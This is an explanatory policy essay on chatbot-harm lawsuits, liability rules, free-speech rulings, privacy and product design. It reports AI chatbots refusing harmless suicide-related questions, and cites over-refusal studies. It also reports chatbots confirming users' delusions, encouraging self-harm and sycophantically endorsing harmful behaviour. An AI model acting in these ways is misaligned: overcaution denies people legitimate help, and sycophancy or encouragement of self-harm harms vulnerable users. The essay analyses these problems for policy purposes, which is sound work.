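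When hundreds of millions of people use a product, almost any repair comes before someone's injury. A company can't avoid this by delaying the repair, since more people would be hurt and its knowledge of the fault would look worse. *Ault*'s reasoning fits chatbots fairly well, and OpenAI's record is consistent with it. OpenAI introduced parental controls and retrained its model within two months of the Raines' suit, and it announced both changes.

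Courts often treat an internal investigation as separate from the repair that follows, so a memo explaining why a classifier failed may be admissible even when the new classifier is not. A cautious company might therefore not write the memo, or might have its lawyers direct the investigation, which can make the memo confidential. Engineers elsewhere in the company could then repeat the mistake.

How often this happens is unknown, because outsiders can't count unwritten memos. Companies are sometimes candid despite legal risk. In the week before families sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, but the company later fought to keep the shooter's chats sealed. Liability probably discourages companies from sharing evidence and frank analysis more than it discourages them from making repairs.

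### Confidential settlements

Most civil cases in the United States end without a trial, usually in a settlement. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including one by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. The companies did not disclose the terms.

A family may have good reasons to accept a confidential settlement. It provides money without years of delay and spares parents a trial in which lawyers would examine their child's mental health in public. The drawbacks mostly affect other people. There is no verdict on whether the product was defective, and the agreement may require the family's lawyers to return or destroy the company's documents, so the next family has to obtain the evidence again. This is less of a problem when cases are coordinated, because the same evidence remains in use in the other cases if OpenAI settles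 with one family. Judges could reduce the problem further by refusing to approve terms that stop anyone from giving safety information to a regulator.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, which settles a question that American courts are still arguing about. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and EU countries have until that day to write it into national law. GPT-4o came out before that date, so most of the conduct in the American lawsuits would fall under the older rules.

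The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which could include a psychotic episode. If the defective part of a companion site is the model it rents, both the site and the model's developer can be liable.

A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but courts can make this easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must also presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

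Suppose a woman in Lyon has a psychotic episode after using a new chatbot for three months, and her chat log shows that it repeatedly confirmed her delusions. She might not be able to explain how the model's training led to those replies. If she showed that a defect and a causal link were both likely, the company would have to disprove them. This presumption would not help her much if the log were missing.

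Under the directive, a company can also be liable for a defect that its own update introduced, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A court may consider a recall in deciding whether a product was defective, which gives companies a reason to avoid calling a fix a recall. But a court can't find a product defective only because a better version came out later, so releasing an ordinary improvement carries less legal risk.

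Chatbot companies have one promising defence, which is that a chatbot's medical advice is information. The directive's introductory text says that information is not a product, and in 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice. That argument seems stronger when the software has adapted its replies to one person for months.

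### Damages, court orders and negotiated changes

Damages can pay for treatment or compensate a family, and a large award gives every company in the industry a reason to be more careful. But a jury that awards damages doesn't tell the company what to change. A company could pay and keep the same design if that were cheaper.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It works well for a specific act, such as keeping a suspected stalker's account blocked. An injunction against sycophancy is harder to write. An order to fix GPT-4o would have been useless once OpenAI retired the model, and hidden instructions dictated by a judge would soon be out of date. A better order would set a maximum failure rate, as a recall rule could, and require an independent expert to test each new version.

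The parties can agree on such terms themselves, probably in more detail than a judge would impose. States have more bargaining power here than most families because they can seek penalties on behalf of many users and don't urgently need money. Social media offers a recent precedent. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that juries or judges in New Mexico and California found prominent companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026. Meta reached a large settlement with states that August. A public agreement with a chatbot company could make binding some of the requests that attorneys general made in 2025, such as outside tests and notices to affected users. Someone would have to keep checking compliance, since a company can meet its obligations with one model and break them with the next.

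### Protecting reports without hiding evidence

Legal protection for incident reports would encourage companies to file them. But if that protection covered everything in a report, a company could hide damaging facts from a grieving family by putting them in the report.

American law already separates facts from analysis in other fields. Hospitals can share certain safety analyses in confidence, but a patient's lawyers can still get the original medical record. In aviation, plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages, but they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collect.

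For chatbots, a similar rule could protect a voluntary report about a near miss and the engineers' opinions on its cause. It should not protect the conversation log, model version, classifier scores or earlier complaints, even if the company attached them to the report. If an engineer had written that the release was a mistake, a family suing the company would lose that useful admission. The family's own expert could still replay the conversation and reach the same conclusion, but only if the company had kept the records. The law should therefore withdraw the protection from any company that deletes them.

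## Free expression, privacy and product design

A US court can order a chatbot company to pay damages, and a legislature can make it file reports or change its product. If the chatbot's replies are protected speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both, because it restricts the government's power to punish or compel speech. The amendment doesn't stop a company from fixing its chatbot voluntarily, but the fix can reduce users' privacy or take away useful answers or a companion they valued.

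### The Garcia ruling

Character.AI raised a free-speech defense when Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case.

Conway first let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Courts had previously let sellers argue on behalf of their customers, as when a beer vendor challenged a ban on selling beer to young men. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011. Conway answered that games were protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

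Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular view carries out its owner's choice, but that perhaps no human has made that choice if a language model decides which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the language model's decision, and she declined to treat it as speech at that stage of the case.

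Garcia's complaint challenged both the chatbot's words and the app's design. Conway allowed the product claims only where they arose from the design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. That limit may let a court put off the speech question, but perhaps not for long, because the mannerisms, unlike age checks, appear mostly in the chatbot's words.

The ruling left the main question open, and it doesn't bind other judges. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a company has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed it. The same argument has since come up in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

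In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision doesn't settle whether chatbot output is speech, because people can be liable for defamation even though it is speech.

### Speech, product or both

Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, and that letting the government decide what AI may write is the worse alternative. If output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor.

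On the other side, Garcia's lawyers argued that speech needs a human who intends to communicate something. They cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a "talking" cat whose owners exhibited him for money, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The court held that a cat has no right to free speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) leans towards this side, because no person chooses a language model's message before it generates the words. But it also quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who warns that restricting an AI's speech might violate people's rights.

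The argument from users' rights seems the stronger of the two, since a reader can learn from a text no matter who or what produced it. But winning that argument wouldn't make a company immune. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. In 2014, however, Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it.

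Dangerous medical advice more directly raises the question of whether a chatbot is a product or speech. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. A chatbot company can cite that case, but a chatbot, unlike a book, can prompt users for details, store their answers and adapt its advice to them. A chatbot can reasonably be considered both, because the app is a product and its replies are often speech.

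### Rules on content and rules on design

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law, meaning one that depends on what someone says. The government must then show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. If a law applies regardless of content, the government generally has to show only that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

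Rules that switch off memory, block notifications at night or end a session after an hour appear not to depend on content, unlike a ban on replies that encourage self-harm. Legislators like such design rules partly for this reason, but the rules have a mixed record in social media cases.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a California rule hiding like counts from minors by default was content-based and likely unconstitutional. In February 2026, a federal judge in Virginia blocked daily time limits for minors, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). Another judge blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can cause harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

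These rulings were preliminary, and social media differs from a chatbot because limits on it cut users off from other people's posts. The rulings still suggest which default settings in Adam's Law are most open to legal challenge. A session limit stops all use of the chatbot, including for homework and political debate. The industry group TechNet objected that the limits would cover a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school work. A court might accept a memory setting more easily because the child can still ask anything and get an answer.

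A ban on excessive sycophancy is harder to classify. It applies to any subject, but an operator can't follow it without judging whether the chatbot should have agreed with the user. A group of startups told California legislators that the rule was too vague and invited censorship. A narrower ban, such as one against urging a child to hide suicidal thoughts from adults, still depends on content but is much easier to follow and defend.

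### When a report becomes compelled speech

Reporting laws compel companies to speak, so they also raise First Amendment problems. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that, under this test, a state may generally require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in its advertising to prevent deception. Courts have extended the test to some other disclosures but disagree about how far it goes.

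California relied on it to defend a law that made social media companies report to the state twice a year. According to Reason, companies had to explain whether and how their terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and count the posts they had flagged in each. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the trial court upheld the law because it considered a company's account of its existing policies factual and uncontroversial.

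On appeal, the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law probably failed. A company can't count posts under "disinformation" without taking a position on a disputed idea. The court suggested alternatives, such as making companies disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. Goldman objected in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that these aren't real alternatives, because the court acknowledged that they might be unconstitutional too.

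A requirement that chatbot companies report every death that a family, doctor or police force has told them about, with the date and model version, would probably survive a free-speech challenge. A company could comply without expressing a view, and could add that it denies responsibility. Treadmill makers already file similar reports. A requirement to report deaths that the chatbot "caused" would be harder to defend, because companies usually dispute causation.

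Under the other duty, the company must count replies that express "harmful" opinions about life, death or mental illness. Someone would have to decide whether a conversation about life as suffering, like those Mathias Habib's family describes, is harmful or ordinary philosophy. That is close to what the court rejected in the X case. A duty to count replies that encourage a suicide plan the user has described would fall somewhere between the two, because it requires judgment about a specific kind of dangerous reply rather than about an opinion.

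Two later rulings on mandatory disclosure had different outcomes. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The judge cautioned, LawAI notes, that the challenger, xAI, might still win as the case develops. In Colorado, another judge blocked a rule requiring social media companies to tell minors about social media's supposed effects on health, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). The health effects of chatbots are disputed too, so a mandatory health warning could meet the same objection, though a notice that the chatbot isn't human would not.

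### When caution does harm

A company worried about lawsuits may make its chatbot avoid the subject of suicide altogether. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions, and the researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times, for 9,000 replies in total.

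None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the risk levels in between. Gemini's odds of answering directly were about 91% lower than ChatGPT's, and it often declined even harmless questions about statistics. The test used single questions and 2025 models, so it shows how uneven the caution was but not how users reacted to it.

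In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI during a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone they knew. A reply that only gives a hotline number may send such a person back to the options they were avoiding. The sample is small, and the study doesn't show that hotline messages are useless. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered human connection essential in a crisis, so a good reply would keep the conversation open while helping the user contact someone.

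Refusals also affect people who are in no danger. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested 32 models on harmless requests that looked dangerous. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more of these harmless ones, with a correlation of almost 0.9. Developers can make models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved in both ways. But a company in a hurry will find it easier to make a filter stricter than more accurate.

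A strict filter might stop a novelist from writing a suicidal character, a researcher from sorting interviews with people who have survived a suicide attempt, or a teenager from asking whether self-harm scars fade. Most of these users will leave, and a company that counts only harmful replies will record an improvement.

### The privacy case and the safety reply

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, partly because they assume nobody is reading. If they learn that software scans every message and may pass it to a stranger, some will stop confiding, and these may include the people who most need help. Reviewers may also read many private conversations that a classifier flagged by mistake.

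Storing conversations creates further risks. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The general order lasted until September and covered users who had nothing to do with the dispute. Conversations that a company keeps for safety can likewise be used in a divorce case or criminal investigation, or exposed in a data breach.

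Age checks can require everyone, including adults, to prove who they are. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had handled for age-related appeals. California's method, which starts in 2027, reveals much less. A parent sets the child's age on a phone or computer, and apps receive only an age bracket. The method fails if the parent enters the wrong age or the child borrows an adult's phone.

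US courts have become more willing to accept age rules. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, and a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its social media law for minors in June 2026. Masnick and Gellis warn in *Netchoice stories* that such requirements are spreading to other kinds of sites.

Notifying a parent can endanger a child if the parent is violent or if the child has told the chatbot that he is gay. A police visit to a suicidal person can end in a forced hospital stay or in violence. Fear of either response could keep users from mentioning suicide at all.

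Those who favor safety reporting reply that the company already has the conversation, and ignoring it protects nobody. OpenAI had flagged Adam Raine's messages and banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. A rule that forbids a company to act when it knows someone is in immediate danger is hard to defend. Software can screen conversations first so that people read only the most serious ones, and a notice can leave out the chat itself.

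Together, these arguments support automated checks for acute danger, with human review before anyone outside the company is told, but not sending the police after every flag. For self-harm, a contact the user chose in advance is a better first call than the police. A parent is usually the right person to tell about a child, provided the reviewer can make an exception when the parent is the danger.

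### Narrower ways to collect evidence

Investigators don't need every user's conversations. The table compares four ways to collect less.

| Method | What investigators get | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that users or families submit | Full conversations, with consent | Users who believe the chatbot, and families without access |
| Redacted logs | The wording, without names and places | Details that explain the harm, if the redaction removes them |
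| Aggregate reports | Counts of complaints and serious flags for each model version | Anything that requires reading or replaying a conversation |
| Time-limited preservation | A complete record after a serious flag or complaint | Harm that nobody notices before the deadline |

Consent is a good basis for research, but a user who submits a chat may also reveal what a friend or partner told them in confidence. Redaction should therefore cover other people as well as the user.

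Even a count can identify someone. If a small site reports one suicide attempt by a teenager in March, classmates may guess who it was. To prevent this, the site could combine small groups or add random noise to each count. Noise that changes a count by two on average would barely affect a total of 9,000 but would make a count of one uninformative. Because deaths are rare and important, a regulator should receive the exact number in confidence.

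Which conversations a company preserves matters as much as how long it keeps them. If it saved every conversation that a classifier flags, most would be false alarms. It would keep far fewer if it saved only those that a human reviewer considers serious or that a user or relative complains about. The company could deny its training and advertising teams access to these copies. A 90-day limit would be too short for many families. Alice Carrier's mother sued about 11 months after her daughter's death, so even a one-year limit would have left her little time to spare.

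### The commercial conflict

The qualities that make a chatbot pleasant can also keep a harmful conversation going. Memory saves a user from explaining her illness again, but it can carry a false belief into every new chat. Warmth may comfort a lonely user and give him less reason to call a friend.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single sycophantic exchange left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Users also trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again. A company that trains its chatbot on user ratings, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 rollback, can therefore reward sycophancy when it should be fixing it.

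*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) describes this pressure inside OpenAI. In October 2025, the month OpenAI released its mental health improvements, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

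Long conversations can lose a company money when a subscriber pays a flat fee, because every reply uses computing power. The company wants that subscriber to renew and free users to come back, but lawsuits and bad publicity counter that incentive. In 2025, the state attorneys general asked companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about model safety. One way to do this would be to let the safety team block a release even if user ratings had risen, as OpenAI promised to do after the rollback.

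### Losing GPT-4o

OpenAI had early signs that people might become attached to GPT-4o. In its 2024 safety report on the model, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, OpenAI noted that testers used phrases such as "This is our last day together". The company called for more study of how such bonds might develop.

User protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025. Some of these users said they missed its warmth, while others had built creative work around it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that month that some users had asked for the more flattering style back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them.

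OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, it was about 800,000 people. Some of them saw the change as the loss of a product feature, but others described losing a friend or partner.

Their grief was real, but it doesn't show that the model was safe, because someone whom a chatbot has isolated from friends may miss it more than anyone. Their grief also doesn't show that everyone who protested was unwell, since people mourn closed pubs and cancelled television series too. A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons should tell users why, let them save their conversations, and watch for distress in the following weeks. It may not be able to give much notice if the danger is acute.

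### A filter or a memory limit

Suppose a companion site learns that a user survived a suicide attempt after the chatbot told him his family would be better off without him. He had written something similar weeks earlier, and the site's software had saved it as a note in memory. All the numbers below are invented.

Engineers replay the conversation 300 times with the note and get nine harmful replies (3%). Without the note, they get one (0.3%). Each week the site's classifier detects suicidal thoughts in 2,000 conversations. If each of these has one point at which the chatbot might fail, with the same 3% risk, the site produces about 60 harmful replies a week.

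One possible repair is a narrow filter that runs only in those 2,000 conversations. It looks for replies that agree the user should die or would not be missed. In tests it catches 80% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of other replies. When it blocks a reply, the chatbot writes another one instead of showing a stock hotline message. The other is a memory limit that applies to all of the site's users and stops the chatbot from using notes from their earlier chats.

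| | Narrow filter | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | About 12 harmful replies a week remain, plus any in conversations the classifier misses | About seven remain, and users the classifier misses also benefit |
| Expression | Blocks one idea, in conversations with users at risk | Blocks no idea, but every chat starts without its history |
| Privacy | Uses the scanning that the site already does | The site can store less about everyone |
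| Usefulness | About 400 harmless replies a week need rewriting, if each conversation has 20 replies | Every user has to explain their life again |

The memory limit looks slightly safer, but one harmful reply in 300 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, or 37 harmful replies a week, so the replays don't show that it would be safer than the filter. The limit would also take memory away from every user, including those who rely on the chatbot to remember a diagnosis or the name of a dead child.

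The site should start with the filter, and delete the note from this user's memory after saving a copy for the investigation. The filter suits this incident because the harmful reply is easy to recognise. If the chatbot had worn the user down over weeks with replies that each looked harmless, the filter would have missed them, and the memory limit would have been the better choice. After two weeks, the site should check the filter on new conversations. If the filter catches only half of the harmful replies, about 30 a week would still reach users, and the site should switch off memory in conversations where someone mentions suicide.
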